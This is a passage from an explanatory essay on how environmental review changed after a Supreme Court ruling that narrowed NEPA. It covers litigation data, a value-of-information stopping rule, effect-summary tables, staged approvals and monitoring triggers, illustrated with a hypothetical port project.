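Paterson argues that legal power has replaced foreseeability as the test of what an agency must study. Burning the fuel made from Keystone XL's oil would have caused 61% to 79% of the oil's life-cycle emissions, and nobody doubted that people would burn it. Under the new test, the State Department could have left those emissions out because it doesn't regulate drivers. He also cites a 1989 ruling in which the Supreme Court required the Forest Service to discuss measures for reducing a ski resort's harm, even though the agency had no power to impose them. In his view, disclosure was meant to inform people even when the agency couldn't act.

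The division of powers between agencies can also leave a gap in assessment. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, gives the example of gas for export. One agency approves the pipeline and the terminal, while others approve the wells. The wells and the terminal depend on each other, but no agency has to assess them together.

The case for the ruling is that environmental review had become slow, speculative and easy for opponents to use against projects. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages. Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied 355 projects for which agencies completed impact statements between 2010 and 2018, in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. Opponents challenged 28% of the projects in court before construction, and 89% of those cases included a NEPA claim. The litigation rate was 50%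 for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar power, so the lawsuits also delayed projects that would have reduced emissions. Dobkin cites an estimate that the median NEPA lawsuit lasts 23 months.

Other researchers have found little evidence that litigation is excessive, and the rate varies greatly. The estimate Dobkin cites puts it at 30.8% of statements for the Forest Service but 1.9% for the Department of Energy. Reviews were also getting faster before the ruling, according to figures from the Council that the Department of the Interior quotes:

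| Period | Median time to complete a statement | Statements completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 3.5 years | 621 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.1 years | 436 |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 232 |

Interior replies that agencies may have been faster because they had fewer statements to write. In 2023, Congress also set a two-year deadline and a normal limit of 150 pages.

These figures show that review is expensive, but not how much of the delay came from studying indirect effects, the part of review the Court cut. The savings may also be smaller than supporters hope. Dobkin expects some opponents to sue under other federal, state or local laws instead, and Kranz and Perls warn in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (2025) that hurried reviews could provoke more lawsuits. Agencies can now omit a project's largest effect, as Paterson says, but the ruling limits only what opponents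 can force an agency to study. Kavanaugh distinguished what a court may order from what an agency should do as good policy, and the Board published its emissions estimate even though it didn't have to.

### A stopping rule

Neither foreseeability nor legal power is a good guide for a reviewer who wants to make the right decision. Many foreseeable effects are too small to study, and a harm outside one agency's powers may be within another's. It is more useful to ask whether further study is likely to change what somebody does. Both opinions in the railway case quote an earlier ruling that ties the extent of a review to the "usefulness" of new information. Economists have a way to calculate this, called the value of information. In its simplest form, a study is worth doing if

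chance that the study averts a loss × size of the loss > cost of the study, including delay

Suppose a study would cost $7 million and might avert a loss of $300 million. The study is worth doing if its chance of averting the loss is higher than 7 ÷ 300, or about 2.3%. At a 5% chance it would save $15 million on average, and at a 1% chance only $3 million.

The reviewer can estimate that chance in parts. If the harm is 25% likely to be real, the study is 50% likely to detect it, and the planner is 40% likely to change the plan in response, then the chance is

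0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05

If officials will build the port whatever the study finds, the last number is zero, which makes the result zero. Sotomayor argued similarly that the Board could not have acted on a study of the wells. But state regulators who approve wells might have, so the reviewer should count everyone who could use the findings.

Delay is often the largest part of the cost. If the researchers charge $1 million and the other $6 million comes from holding up construction for six months, running the study while engineers are still designing the berths would cut the cost to $1 million. Even the 1% chance would then justify the study.

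A fuller calculation also includes the cost of avoiding the harm and the risk of a false alarm. If a safer design costs $60 million, a successful study saves $240 million instead of $300 million. At a 5% chance, that averages $12 million. If there is also a 1% chance that the study wrongly stops a plan worth $200 million, the reviewer subtracts another $2 million. The remaining $10 million still exceeds the cost of the study. The developer shouldn't make this calculation alone, because it pays the $7 million while other people may bear the $300 million loss.

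### Where the rule fails

Harm that nobody can undo makes study before approval more valuable. Suppose a plan will gain $100 million if it is safe and lose $200 million if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Building now gives an expected gain of

0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million

Waiting a year for a study that settles the question costs $10 million, but the planner then builds only if the plan is safe:

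0.8 × $100 million − $10 million = $70 million

If the planner could instead build now and reverse any damage for a total loss of $40 million, building now would give $72 million and waiting would no longer pay. But this calculation needs a price for the permanent loss, and people don't agree on the price of a species or a way of life. In such cases, the reviewer should describe the loss without pricing it and leave the choice to someone who answers to the public.

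The rule also requires a probability, which may be impossible to estimate. Nobody in 1930 could have estimated the chance that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The reviewer can ask specialists whether the chance is above the break-even figure of 2.3%, but if their answers range from 0.1% to 10%, the reviewer can't use the rule to decide.

Enormous losses cause the opposite problem. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a $10 trillion loss is worth $10 million, so anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe could justify one $7 million study after another. The reviewer should ask for evidence for each step of the catastrophe before multiplying the probability by the loss, and for a reason to think the study would reveal the danger.

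### What a better summary contains

When a reviewer decides against a study, the summary should still show the gap. For each kind of effect, it should give the size, the range, the people who bear it, the planner's confidence and what nobody examined. For the port, with invented ranges, it could look like this:

| Kind of effect | Estimate and range | Who bears it | Confidence | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
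| Benefits | $29 million a year (15 to 40) | 4 million shoppers, 1,500 new workers | Medium | Lorries taken off roads to other ports |
| Direct | 40 hectares of eelgrass lost (36 to 45) | 80 fishers | High | Unwritten fishing agreements |
| Cumulative | 380 hectares left with the ferry terminal (360 to 395); fish need 400 | 80 fishers, fish buyers | Medium | Fertiliser from lawns, boat anchors |
| Indirect | Rents up 5% (0 to 10) | 12,000 tenants lose, 3,000 landlords gain | Low | Towns further inland |
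| Diffuse | 40 seconds a day each (20 to 70) | 600,000 commuters | Medium | Illness from lorry exhaust |
| Systemic | Two smaller harbours decline; chance unknown | 300 pilots and crane crew, importers in a strike | Low | Rival ports' plans |

The table takes up less than a page, so a tight page limit doesn't justify omitting it. The planner should define the confidence levels. For example, "high" could mean someone measured the effect at the site, "medium" that the estimate comes from similar places, and "low" that it is a judgment. A range means little unless the planner also says how often she expects the true figure to fall inside it.

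The last column is the easiest to abuse. A cautious planner could list fifty trivial gaps, which would make the one about the rival ports' plans hard to spot. The reviewer can ask for only the gaps that might change the decision, with the cost of filling each one, and then apply the stopping rule. If an AI system wrote the summary, the reviewer should also have someone trace at least one row back to the working files, because a system can produce a neat range without any evidence.

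### Approving a plan in stages

Some effects will be missing from even the best summary because nobody could have foreseen them. This leads to what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline followed this pattern closely, as Henderson predicted in 1925. CFCs fit it less well, because governments agreed to cut them 13 years after the first warning and agreed three years after that to phase them out, helped by the development of substitutes.

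Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to reverse. One way is to approve a plan in stages, so the planner has to show results before continuing. A city could use its AI system for benefit claims in one district for a year while keeping enough caseworkers to take over. Staging helps only if the irreversible step comes late. Approving the port's berths one at a time would do little to protect the eelgrass if the dredgers destroy most of it before the first berth opens.

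An expiry date makes officials decide again whether to continue a plan, and anyone who wants to continue it has to justify it. In practice, renewal can become automatic. American permits to discharge pollution into rivers last at most five years, but an expired permit can stay in force while officials consider an application to renew it. Congress set many of its 2017 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2025, then made most of them permanent in July 2025, when letting them lapse would have raised people's taxes. An expiry date works better if an independent evaluation is due before it and ending the plan is still practical.

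### Monitoring with triggers

Monitoring can catch an unexpected effect during a plan, provided that someone has decided beforehand which result will require action. The trigger has to come well before the danger point:

trigger = limit + (yearly loss × years needed to respond) + measurement error

Suppose the ferry company builds elsewhere, so the port leaves 460 hectares of eelgrass. The fish need 400. If an unexpected disease could kill 10 hectares a year, officials would need three years to stop the loss, and surveys can be wrong by 15 hectares, the trigger should be

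400 + (10 × 3) + 15 = 445 hectares

If officials waited until a survey showed 400 hectares, the bay could have 370 or fewer by the time their response took effect. A trigger of 458 hectares would be too cautious, because ordinary survey error could set it off.

Monitoring is not enough when a plan's harm can't be undone by the time it appears. Even with perfect measurements of CFCs building up in the air, the gas already released would have stayed there for decades. Monitoring is also limited to what people choose to measure, so the planner should track a few broad signs of trouble, such as the fishers' total catch, as well as the effects she expects.

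Adaptive management takes this further by treating a plan as an experiment. Managers predict the results of their actions, measure what happens and adjust. This approach has worked well for American duck hunting. Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used several competing models to set yearly hunting limits, giving more weight to the models that best predict the next duck count. Officials make the same decision every year, have a reliable survey and can reverse a mistake the following season.

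Few plans have all these advantages. In 2007 Carl Walters, one of the method's founders, reviewed more than 100 attempts to use it in managing fisheries. In most, nobody carried out the planned experiment, and the few that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. Surveys cost money every year, and managers may not want evidence that their policy is failing. A planner can also promise to adapt instead of doing the analysis, so a phrase such as "we will adjust as we learn" should not by itself reassure a reviewer.

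Before approving the port on such a promise, the reviewer should ask who will survey the eelgrass in year ten, who will publish the results and who can order the dredgers to stop. She can also require the port authority to deposit the money for surveys and replanting before work begins, because a later director may want to spend it on something else.
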